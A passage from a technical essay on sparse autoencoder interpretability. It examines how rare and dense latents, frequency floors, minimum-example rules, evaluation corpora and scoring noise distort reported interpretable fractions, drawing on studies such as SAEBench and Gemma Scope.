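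The replication also shows that a frequency floor does not carry over from one dictionary to another. Frequency is at best a rough proxy for whatever makes these rare latents uninterpretable. By the end of training, most of the latents in Nanda's rare group fired on 3 to 10 tokens in 100,000, so a floor of one in a million, as in A/1, would have removed few of them. Nanda's own floor of one in 10,000 would have removed both the left hump of A/16 and latents that fire on about one token in 100,000, which Bricken and colleagues found almost all interpretable.

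### Latents on their way to dying

One reader replied to Nanda that the group consists of latents that are dying during training but are not yet dead. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that more of their ultralow latents die with longer training. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the process slows as the latent fires less often. Nanda used 4,096 tokens per training batch, so a latent that fires on one token in a million is updated in about one batch in 244. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million is updated in about one batch in 2,440.

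The commenter also plotted the offsets and dot products for Nanda's SAE. The dot products closely resembled those in Anthropic's plot, which suggests that the rare latents were not detecting and rebuilding any real signal. The offsets were less helpful, because a latent that is ceasing to fire should have a large negative offset, as Anthropic's rare latents did, and Nanda's did not.

The shared direction also fits this account. Training pushes a useless latent towards the weights w that make its average activation as small as possible:

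minimise the average of ReLU(w·x + c) over all tokens

Geometrically, this means finding a flat boundary with nearly all the data on one side. If one boundary does this best, all the dying latents move towards it and fire only on the few data points on the other side, which need not share a meaning. If a researcher rules out that boundary, the latents can settle on the next best one, as in Nanda's failed repair.

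Nanda found the argument persuasive. If it is right, the frequency of these latents should keep falling for as long as training continues. His own training log does not fit this well, because the group's frequencies started to drift upwards after about 1.6 billion tokens. But he was regularly resetting every latent with a frequency below one in 100,000, so the latents that had come closest to dying were no longer in the record. The commenter suggested a cleaner test, in which a random subset of the rare latents is tracked without being reset.

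A few months later Anthropic identified the shared direction. The rare latents have almost all of their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons, but also large weights elsewhere. Anthropic's SAEs subtract a constant vector b from the input before encoding it, so for a weakly active neuron j, the difference xⱼ − bⱼ is close to the same number mⱼ on every token. A weight wⱼ of the opposite sign adds the negative amount wⱼmⱼ on every token, which has the same effect as lowering the latent's offset. Whenever training makes the latent fire less, it both lowers the offset and increases the magnitude of these weights.

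This would explain why the direction recurs across seeds, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model and don't depend on the SAE's seed. It may also explain the missing negative offsets in Nanda's SAE, if the encoder weights had the same effect. Anthropic concluded that the sparsity penalty kills these latents before they learn a useful direction. The team asked readers to treat its notes like results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting, but together with the reader's argument they make a good case that these latents are failures. The case covers SAEs with a sparsity penalty on small models. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, so a group of rarely firing latents there would need its own explanation.

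### Rare latents that stand for something

The low end of the histogram can contain both failed latents and real ones. Concepts vary widely in how often they appear in text, and researchers build wide dictionaries partly to capture the less common ones. Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept's frequency predicts if it has a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually had none. The frequency at which concepts tended to have a latent was similar in all four categories. They expect that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

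The next table applies their threshold of slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. The third column assumes an L0 of 300, the upper limit they give.

| Dictionary | Live latents | Average frequency of a live latent | Concept frequency with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 9,100 | about 1 in 2.7 million |
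| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 12 million |

Most of the concepts that the widest dictionary adds to the narrowest have frequencies between one in a million and one in 12 million. If each of these had a latent that fired once per mention, a floor of one in a million would remove all of those latents. In practice, latents often fire on several tokens per mention and on related text, so many would stay above the floor. Even so, the floor would remove a larger share of the latents gained from the extra width than of the others.

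How many latents a frequency floor removes depends on the distribution of firing frequencies. Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If firing frequencies followed this rule, capped at 100% of tokens, then with 12 million live latents and an L0 of 300, the nth latent would fire on about 21/n of tokens. The rarest would fire on one token in 570,000, so a floor of one in a million would remove nothing. A floor of one in 100,000 would remove every latent after the first 2.1 million, or 82% of the live ones. Real frequencies will not follow this curve exactly, but raising the floor tenfold can evidently change the share of live latents removed from none to most.

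Other work also finds that ordinary SAEs represent rare concepts poorly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for this reason. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no proper latent for purple underparts, because very few of the photographs show them. The same paper cautions against crediting width too quickly, because the scores for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even for an untrained SAE. With more latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance, and a chance fit is easier to find when the concept has only a few examples.

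Another possible test is whether a latent turns up again in a separate training run. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* trained dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents on one small language model and compared each latent with its closest match in a larger dictionary. The similarities also formed two humps, one near 1 and one near 0.3, and the lower hump nearly matched what random vectors would give. As dictionaries grew, the number of latents with a close match rose, but their share fell from over 90% at 256 latents to under 25% at 4,096. The unmatched latents could be dead units, responses to noise, or real concepts absent from the larger dictionary, and the author had no evidence to tell which. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this split was connected to the two humps in firing frequency.

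Recurrence is an unreliable guide to whether a latent is interpretable. Nanda's shared direction recurred almost exactly but appears to stand for no concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two SAEs of 32,768 latents that differed only in their random seed. Most latents that appeared in only one of them had low or average interpretability scores, but a significant fraction scored high. A rule that excluded every unmatched latent would have removed the high-scoring ones too.

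### Whether rare latents survive rewording

A latent for a concept should still fire when a text expressing that concept is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase texts on which a latent was active and recorded how often the latent was still active on the paraphrases. They call this probability the latent's sensitivity.

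The sensitivity of latents classed as rare fell from 0.650 in an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32 to 0.585 in one with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Common latents stayed above 0.95 in both. To separate the effects of width and k, the team trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497 on average, while width made a difference of only about two percentage points. This happens because latents compete for the k places, and a small change in wording can let others overtake a weakly active latent just above the cut-off. After a paraphrase, 94% of the active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

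Width alone did not make the rare latents less stable. But "rare" in this study means active on 0.5% to 5% of the sample, which is at least 5,000 times as often as one in a million. The team left out latents below 0.5% because these had too few examples for a stable estimate. In the widest SAE, that removed about 8,800 of the 11,892 live latents, or 74%. The results may not extend to the latents that were left out. Sensitivity also did not always fall with frequency, since the rare group was more stable than the middle one in SAEs with shorter training.

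An unstable latent can still be easy to explain. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared latents that switch off when a prompt becomes more specific with latents that stay active. The two groups had similar automated interpretability scores, with averages often within each other's error bars. Huang and colleagues point out that some infrequent latents may track particular wordings, and these should switch off when the wording changes. Low sensitivity is therefore a weak reason to treat a rare latent as uninterpretable. It does matter for the explanation, because a label such as "election campaigns" is too broad if the latent fires on only half of the ways to write about them.

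### What a handful of examples does to a rating

Having few examples can raise or lower a latent's rating. The rating rises when the examples are near copies of one another. Web text is full of licence notices, cookie warnings and syndicated articles, so a latent may fire on the same sentence in ten places. An obvious explanation then fits every example. If the test examples come from the same pool, they are copies too, and the latent gets a perfect score although nobody has checked how it behaves on other text.

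Even without copies, a perfect record on a few examples proves little. If all n examples fit the explanation, the share of the latent's firings that fit could still be as low as this, at 95% confidence:

0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 97% for 100 examples, 86% for 20, and 55% for 5. If 20 examples include only four distinct texts, n is effectively 4 and the limit drops to 47%.

A latent's rating goes down when the rater sees too little to form an idea of what it responds to, or when the test is inconclusive. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, uses a test that illustrates both problems. The judge sees four passages on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and picks the odd one out, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Each latent gets between 24 and 54 trials. In the paper, a latent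 counts as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time. The paper's code also records a looser criterion, accuracy significantly above chance. The table shows how the two rules would work with only four trials.

| Rule | Who takes the test | Passes with 4 trials | Passes with 24 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% correct | a judge who only guesses | 18% | 0.1% |
| Significantly above chance (p < 0.05) | a judge who is right 60% of the time | 48% | 99% |

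When there are few trials per latent, a fixed cut-off lets meaningless latents pass, while a significance test rejects more than half of the latents that should pass. A drop in the interpretable fraction at low firing frequencies could therefore reflect worse latents or less evidence, and a rise could come from lucky guesses and copied text. A researcher could separate these effects by testing every latent on the same number of examples, each from a different document. For the rarest latents, this would require searching a much larger corpus.

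### Scores by frequency

In the protein model, latents that fired less often were more likely to be interpretable. An initial sample from a high-frequency band contained almost no crisply interpretable latents. A second sample took 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and 141 of them passed a screening step. Of these, 61 (43%) met the looser criterion, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A minimum-frequency cutoff in the middle of this range would have excluded many of the latents that could be explained. Because the sample starts at the 20th percentile, it doesn't cover the rarest fifth of latents.

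*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) groups latents by frequency on a logarithmic scale and measures how well a classifier can predict each one from a text's general meaning. Within every group, some latents were much easier to predict than others. Highly specific and very generic latents both tended to be hard to predict. The authors then relabeled 20 latents from each end of the predictability range and tested the new labels. Poor latent quality did not explain the difference in predictability. Specificity, which is common among rare latents, therefore made a latent harder to predict from a text's topic without making it meaningless.

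Neither result establishes whether latents with firing rates near one in a million are interpretable. The main evidence is still the impression of Bricken and colleagues and of Nanda that almost nothing in the ultralow group makes sense. Both studied one-layer models using SAEs with a large group of failed latents, so their impression is weak evidence about rare latents in a wide dictionary for a large model.

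### Moving the floor

Researchers who want a frequency floor can point to those failed groups and to how little Nanda's SAE loses without them. They can also argue that no rating is better than one based on three examples. But both arguments apply only to particular latents, and a frequency floor removes good and bad latents alike. Checking the shared encoder direction and the dot product would identify the failed group more directly, and would still count a rare latent whose encoder and decoder work.

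There is also no common standard for what counts as rare. *ContextBench* (2025), which collects latents from two public sets of SAEs, defines low density as firing on less than 0.1% of tokens in one set and less than 0.012% in the other. These thresholds are 1,000 and 120 times as high as one in a million. *ContextBench* scaled the second threshold to the size of the SAE, which makes sense because the average firing frequency, L0/N, falls as width grows. A floor at one hundredth of the average firing frequency of live latents would be about one in 340,000 for Anthropic's narrowest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and one in 4 million for its widest.

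Filters like these can be easy to miss in a paper. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 random latents from those that pass an activation threshold and a minimum number of contexts. The average score therefore describes only latents that passed the filter, which the paper calls "interpretable features" before scoring them.

The formula over frequency groups shows what a change of floor can do. Take a dictionary of 100,000 latents with these assumed values:

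| Firing frequency | Share of the dictionary | Interpretable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| dead | 5% | 0% |
| below 1 in 1 million | 10% | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 50% |
| above 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 85% |

With a floor of one in a million, the counted set is the last two groups:

p = (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.85) / (0.25 + 0.60) = 74.7%

With a floor of one in 100,000, only the last group remains and p is 85%. The reported figure has risen by ten points, although the SAE is the same and the whole-dictionary fraction is 64% in both cases. The higher floor also excludes 12,500 interpretable latents from the count, about a fifth of the interpretable latents in the dictionary.

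The earlier formula e(p − q) gives the size of the change. Here, e is now the share of the counted set that the higher floor removes (29%), and q is the interpretable fraction of the removed latents.

The next table varies the least certain assumption, the interpretable fraction of the group between the two floors.

| Interpretable fraction between the floors | Reported with floor at 1 in 1 million | Reported with floor at 1 in 100,000 | Whole-dictionary fraction |
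|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 85% | 57% |
| 50% | 75% | 85% | 64% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| 95% | 88% | 85% | 75% |

With the higher floor, the reported figure is 85% in every row, so a reader cannot tell these dictionaries apart. If the rare latents are better than the common ones, as in the last row, raising the floor lowers the figure. Raising the floor has a larger effect in wider dictionaries, because more of their latents fall between the two floors. For example, if the latents between the floors made up 60% of the dictionary and those above the higher floor only 25%, with the interpretable fractions still at 50% and 85%, raising the floor would increase the reported figure from 60% to 85%.

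## Latents dropped by the scoring procedure

A paper can leave out many rare latents even if it sets no minimum firing frequency, because automated scoring needs examples of text on which a latent fires. A latent with too few examples gets no score, so it isn't counted in the denominator of the reported fraction.

### The floor implied by a minimum number of examples

Suppose a scoring procedure needs at least M activating examples and searches T tokens for them. A latent with firing frequency f fires about fT times, so it usually needs a frequency of at least

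f ≈ M/T

For SAEBench's interpretability test, Karvonen and colleagues run each SAE on 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, in passages of 128 tokens. They sample 1,000 "non-dead" latents. GPT-4o mini explains each latent from passages that activate it, then judges which of 14 passages activate it. Two contain the latent's strongest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours stronger activations, and ten are random. The paper's list of settings for this test gives no minimum number of firings for a non-dead latent. But the judging step alone requires four activating passages, which implies a minimum of about one firing per 500,000 tokens.

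The table compares this with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens per corpus. The figure of ten explanation examples in the second row is an assumption.

| Procedure | Tokens searched | Examples needed | Implied floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, test passages only | 2 million | 4 | 1 in 500,000 |
| SAEBench, with ten more for the explanation | 2 million | 14 | 1 in 143,000 |
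| van der Ben and colleagues, at least one example | 320,000 | 1 | 1 in 320,000 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, ten examples | 320,000 | 10 | 1 in 32,000 |

All four minimum firing rates are higher than the one in a million that Bricken and colleagues used for A/1. The highest, ten firings in 320,000 tokens, would exclude many latents from a wide dictionary. In the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average live latent fires on at most one token in 40,000, or about eight in 320,000. If its firings were independent, it would have at most a 28% chance of reaching ten.

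A minimum of ten examples acts almost like a hard frequency limit. A latent at half the implied floor has a 3% chance of supplying enough examples, and one at twice the floor has over a 99% chance. With a minimum of one, the limit is much more gradual, and the chances are 39% and 86%. In practice the floors are somewhat higher than the formula suggests, because a latent that fires five times in one passage supplies only one example.

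Karvonen and colleagues ignore activations on padding and on the markers for the start and end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them, so a latent that fires only on the start marker looks dead. They also trained their SAEs on contexts of 1,024 tokens but run this test on contexts of 128. A latent that responds to a name last used 500 tokens earlier therefore cannot fire in the test, even if such repetitions are common.

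SAEBench's interpretability scores cover only latents that fired often enough in 2 million tokens, which complicates one of its results. Scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that larger dictionaries have more interpretable latents. They may be right, but if larger dictionaries also have more latents that fire too rarely to be scored, and these are harder to interpret, part of the rise comes from leaving them out.

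SAEBench adapted its test from EleutherAI, an AI research group whose paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced the detection and fuzzing scores described below. According to van der Ben and colleagues' summary of that work, explanations based only on the strongest activations are specific but miss part of what a latent responds to. Random sampling covers more of its range, and sampling from every level of activation can make the explanation too broad. The sampling method also affects which latents can be included. A latent with ten activating passages can fill a list of its ten strongest, but if the procedure requires examples from every activation level, it may have none at some of them.

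### How many candidates receive a score

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether automated scores depend more on the latents or on the details of the scoring procedure. They wanted about 250 active latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and recorded how many latents they had to draw to find enough that could be scored.

A latent counted as active if its highest activation on the evaluation corpus exceeded a threshold set separately for each model. The table shows how many latents were active on at least one of four corpora.

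| | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the dictionary | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Candidates drawn at random | 300 | 2,000 |
| Activation threshold | 0.1 | 100 |
| Latents with at least one example | 258 (86%) | 264 (13%) |
| Latents with ten examples | 143 (48%) | 130 (6.5%) |

The percentages are shares of the candidate latents. On Apertus, seven out of eight candidates had no usable example, and requiring ten examples removed about half of the rest. For most of their experiments, the team accepted latents with as few as one example. This kept more latents, but some explanations were based on fewer than ten examples.

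The other 1,736 candidates on Apertus may not be dead. A latent whose highest activation is 80 misses the threshold of 100 even if it fires thousands of times, whereas *Beyond a Bag of Features* treats any activation above zero as active. Activations run from the hundreds to the thousands on Apertus and are in single digits on Pythia, so some difference in thresholds is reasonable. But the Apertus threshold is at the bottom of that model's usual range, while the Pythia threshold of 0.1 is well below Pythia's. The corpus is also small, at 320,000 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 73% chance of never firing in it.

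The team explains the low yield on Apertus by the SAE's sparsity. On average, 160 of its 65,536 latents fire on each token, so the average latent fires on 0.24% of tokens. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, because at that rate the average latent would fire about 780 times in the 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Either a minority of latents accounts for nearly all the firings, or many latents fire without reaching the threshold of 100. The paper does not give separate counts for latents that never fire and those that fire but fall below the threshold.

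The earlier bounds for the whole-dictionary fraction show how much this matters. The next table assumes that 80% of the scored latents are interpretable, a figure that does not come from the study.

| Model and rule | Share of candidates without a score | Whole-dictionary fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one example | 14% | 69% to 83% |
| Pythia-160M, ten examples | 52% | 38% to 90% |
| Apertus-8B, one example | 87% | 11% to 97% |
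| Apertus-8B, ten examples | 93.5% | 5% to 99% |

For Apertus, the reported 80% would give almost no information about the whole dictionary. The true value is near the lower bound if most of the missing candidates are dead, but it could be much higher if most are working latents with weak activations.

### The evaluation corpus

Both SAEs were trained on the Pile. Van der Ben and colleagues ran them on the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. The number of latents that could be scored depended on the source.

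| Latents with | Pile | C4 | Wikipedia | Code | All four | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one example, Pythia | 258 | 236 | 215 | 223 | 190 | 258 |
| ten examples, Pythia | 143 | 134 | 131 | 133 | 121 | 143 |
| at least one example, Apertus | 244 | 244 | 234 | 221 | 189 | 264 |
| ten examples, Apertus | 130 | 130 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 130 |

On Pythia, every latent that was active on any corpus was also active on the Pile. Replacing the Pile with Wikipedia drops 43 of these 258 latents. Suppose 172 of the remaining 215 are interpretable, so a paper using Wikipedia reports 80%. If the judge reached the same verdicts on those 215 using the Pile, the paper would report 67% if none of the 43 dropped latents were interpretable and 83% if all of them were.

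Requiring at least ten examples also changes which kinds of latents remain. Of the Apertus latents with at least one example in any corpus, 72% were active on all four corpora. Of those with at least ten examples in any corpus, 98% had at least ten in all four. On Pythia the share rises from 74% to 85%. The stricter rule therefore favours latents that fire on both prose and code, and a latent for something found only in source code is more likely to be dropped.

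The comparison between corpora is similarly limited, because Van der Ben and colleagues compared scores only for latents that were active on all four. This gives every compared latent a score on each corpus, but it leaves out 26% of the active latents on Pythia and 28% on Apertus, including the most specialised ones.

Even a latent that stays in the count can be judged interpretable on one corpus but not on another. One latent on Pythia scored 0.81 on the Pile, where its explanation was descriptions of products, services or technical processes. On Wikipedia the explanation was "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" and the score was 0.44. With a cut-off of 0.5, it is interpretable on the Pile but not on Wikipedia. Another latent scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on all four corpora, although its explanation changed from bacteria and disease to computer viruses when the text was code. It would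 count as interpretable every time, but the explanation from code alone would mislead a reader about what it responds to.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since a specialised latent should behave differently on different text. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable rankings between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. They conclude that the score also depends on which passages are sampled.

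### Repeated draws and the cut-off

To isolate that effect, the team kept the corpus fixed and scored each latent five times. Each time they drew 10 passages at random from a pool of the latent's 100 strongest, and Gemini Flash, a model from Google, wrote a new explanation. The same model then judged it in four ways:

- Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection measures how well the judge separates activating passages from random ones, where 0.5 is chance.
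- Fuzzing measures how well the judge recognises whether the marked tokens in a passage are those on which the latent fires.
- Purity measures whether the strongest activations fall on passages that express the explained concept.

They summarised the agreement between draws with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

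The value is 1 when each latent gets the same score in every draw, and 0 when a latent's score in one draw doesn't help predict its score in another. Sample estimates can fall slightly below 0. The team calls anything under 0.5 poor.

| Score | ICC across draws, Pythia | ICC across draws, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
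| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The near-zero ICC values for simulation make individual latents look less consistent than they are, because this version of the ICC counts a shift that raises or lowers all latents together as variance within latents. The average simulation score ranged from −0.13 in one draw to 0.46 in another on Apertus, and from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable in most conditions. The highest and lowest averages came from the same two draws on both models, which suggests that the draws differed systematically. But the ranking of latents also changed between draws. The ten with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than chance would produce.

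One latent on Pythia passes a simulation-score cut-off of 0.5 in one of five draws. The model described it in nearly the same words each time, as algebraic equations and expressions, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50 (0.498 before rounding), −0.01 and −0.18. Its detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

Detection has a different weakness near a cut-off. With ten activating passages, ten random ones and yes-or-no answers, the score can only move in steps of 0.05. On Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores within a draw was about 0.05 to 0.06, so a single changed answer can move a latent past a large share of the others. The steps are bigger for latents with few activating passages. With only two, a changed answer on one of them moves the score by 0.25.

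Noise of this kind biases the reported fraction even if it favours no latent in particular. Suppose the latents' true scores follow a normal distribution whose mean lies d standard deviations above the cut-off. Without noise, the share that passes is Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Random error widens the distribution of measured scores, and the share becomes

Φ(d√ICC)

| ICC | Reported if the true fraction is 84% | Reported if the true fraction is 16% |
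|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.07 | 60% | 40% |

The noise pulls the figure towards 50%, so it understates a high fraction and overstates a low one. Two dictionaries with true fractions of 84% and 16% would look much more alike than they are. Rating more latents would not help, because each new score has the same error. Scoring each latent on several draws and averaging the results does help. For K draws, the reliability of the average is

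K · ICC / (1 + (K − 1) · ICC)

Five draws would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.52, just above what the team considers poor.

The interpretable fraction can also look reproducible across draws when the list of interpretable latents is not. If the ICC is zero and 70% of latents pass in each draw, only 49% pass in both of two given draws and only 17% pass in all five.

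These effects are large compared with the differences that SAE researchers usually want to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues also varied the explaining model, the wording of the explanation and the type of SAE. For every score on both models, the four scoring choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 50% of the variance according to the paper's table and 59% according to its text, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7% in both. They treat these estimates as approximate, because they did not test every combination of choices, and they used a single judge and one layer per model.

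### Latents without a valid score

A latent can have enough examples and still lack a usable score. One cause is a constant prediction, which Bricken and colleagues scored as zero. To measure purity, a judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the procedure discards passages rated 1 as ambiguous. If no passage is rated 2, the concept cannot be tested. A judge may also reply in a format that the software cannot read.

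An author could drop latents that get no valid score, or replace them with spare latents from the dictionary, instead of scoring them as zero. Suppose an author samples 250 latents, 40 of them get no valid score, and 150 of the other 210 are above the cut-off. The interpretable fraction is 60% (150/250) if the 40 are scored as zero and about 71% (150/210) if they are dropped.

| Treatment of the 40 latents | Calculation | Reported fraction |
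|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | 150/250 | 60% |
| Dropped | 150/210 | 71% |
| Replaced until 250 have a valid score | about 179/250 | 71% |

Setting failures to zero gives the lower bound from the earlier formula, (1 − e)p, while dropping or replacing them gives p. Replacement is the hardest to notice. The author would have to draw about 298 latents to get 250 scores, but readers can't tell that any are missing if the paper mentions only the 250.

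The design of the test can also give an unhelpful explanation a fairly high score. In SAEBench, ten of the 14 test passages are random. If none of these activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" to every passage is right ten times out of 14, an accuracy of 71%. An explanation that doesn't help the judge recognise any activating passages would therefore pass a cut-off of 0.7.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use a score that avoids this. They test each explanation on four passages in which the latent is active and four in which it is not. If r⁺ is the share of active passages that the judge accepts and r⁻ the share of inactive ones that it rejects, the score is

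I = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

An explanation scores zero if the judge accepts all the passages or rejects them all. Explanations that match none of the active passages stay in the average as zeros.

The same paper reports a percentage that keeps every sampled latent in the denominator. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from the whole dictionary and counted those that stood for a high-level concept. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document, shared a stable meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. The share that passed was 34.8% for an SAE that takes averages over stretches of text as input and 17.2% for a standard BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that shares its activation budget across a batch of tokens.

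This test is stricter than a general test of interpretability, because a latent for a punctuation mark fails however clear its meaning is. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the 80% or 90% in a paper that counts any clear pattern. Because they apply to the whole dictionary, the gap between 17.2% and 34.8% could come from the number of live latents as well as from their quality. A reader needs to know the share of latents that are live to separate the two.

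The right treatment depends on why scoring failed. An explanation that leads to the same prediction everywhere does not explain the latent, so zero is a fair score. An unreadable reply is an error by the judge, and the obvious remedy is to query it again. When a latent has only two examples, there is too little evidence to score it. Setting it to zero assumes that it is uninterpretable, and dropping it assumes that it resembles the other latents, so it is safer to report such latents separately and give bounds on the interpretable fraction.

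### A reporting checklist without exclusions

Van der Ben and colleagues end with two proposals. The first is a stability check, in which a researcher repeats the scoring with new random draws and treats an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. The second is a minimum checklist for papers that use automated scores:

- the name, size and subject matter of the evaluation corpus
- the number of activating examples and the method of selecting them
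- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explaining model
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked latents

The checklist has no entry for the number of candidates, the activation threshold, the minimum number of examples or the latents that received no score. It also has none for the judging model, although the team acknowledges that this model can influence scores. The paper's appendix covers exclusions better, giving the candidates, thresholds and counts for each corpus. It describes the effect of the corpus on which latents can be scored as a small selection bias. That description may be fair for a study that compares scores on the same latents, but not for a percentage that readers apply to a dictionary.

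An author could fill in all five entries for the Apertus SAE and report that 80% of 264 latents are interpretable without mentioning the 1,736 other candidates. Readers could calculate the bounds given earlier if the list also included how many latents the author drew, how many received a score, and how many dropped out for each reason.

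## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents, which researchers call dense, fire on a tenth, a third or even half of all tokens. A rater has plenty of examples for them but may find nothing the examples have in common. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents reflect something in the language model or a flaw in SAE training. Excluding them from the count usually changes the reported percentage very little, because there are few of them.

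### Cut-offs and counts

A latent usually counts as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, use this cut-off for most of their analyses and raise it to 20% for some comparisons between layers. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, which limits how many can be dense. If D latents each fire on more than a share t of tokens, they contribute more than D·t to L0, so

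D < L0/t

With an L0 of 50 and a cut-off of 10%, a dictionary has fewer than 500 dense latents, however wide it is.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 SAEs they released for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They measured firing frequencies over about 20 million tokens for SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents, all with an L0 of about 50. Most latents fired less often in the wider dictionaries, but a cluster of very high-frequency latents remained. The limit of 500 is 3.1% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary and 0.1% of those in the widest.

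These SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. According to Lieberum and colleagues, earlier work found the same cluster in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which use a separate gate to determine whether a latent fires.

Sun and colleagues studied the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model. In layer 25, the last layer, they found 21 dense latents of one type, which made up 20% of all the dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. The middle layers should have fewer, because the number of dense latents was stable across them and rose in the last two layers.

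### Why the sparsity penalty allows them

A JumpReLU SAE learns by minimising the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of latents active on x)

The average of the second term is

λ · L0 = λ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

One latent that fires on 50% of tokens adds 0.5 to the sum of firing frequencies, the same as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this argument in 2025 to explain why dense latents arise. The sparsity penalty holds down the mean firing frequency but does not depend on the spread of frequencies around that mean. The same is true of TopK, which does not limit how often any one latent is among the k.

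Suppose a dense latent writes along a unit vector that no other latent covers, and the activation vector extends a distance a along it. Firing with strength a lowers the squared error by a² and adds λ to the penalty, so it reduces the total loss whenever a is greater than √λ, no matter how often the latent fires on other tokens. If the language model's activations extend far along some direction on most tokens, a latent for that direction will fire on most tokens.

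Gao and colleagues looked for an extreme case of this. As k approaches the number of entries in the activation vector (768 for GPT-2 small), an SAE can do well by learning the directions that explain the most variance, much as principal component analysis does. They measured how often the densest latents fired on average and found many dense ones from about k = 256, especially at k = 512. At k = 512, widening the dictionary also reduced reconstruction error much less than it did at lower k, and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable to them, though they describe this impression as anecdotal.

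### Removing the dense directions

SAE activations cannot be negative, so a latent can represent only one side of a line. If the language model's activations vary widely in both directions along the line, the SAE needs two latents that point opposite ways. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in such antipodal pairs. Their score for latent i is

sᵢ = the largest value over all other latents j of sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) · sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)

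Here e stands for encoder vectors, d for decoder vectors and sim for cosine similarity. If both similarities are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the team did not see any such pairs. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The roughly 105 dense latents in layer 25 therefore represent fewer than 105 separate directions.

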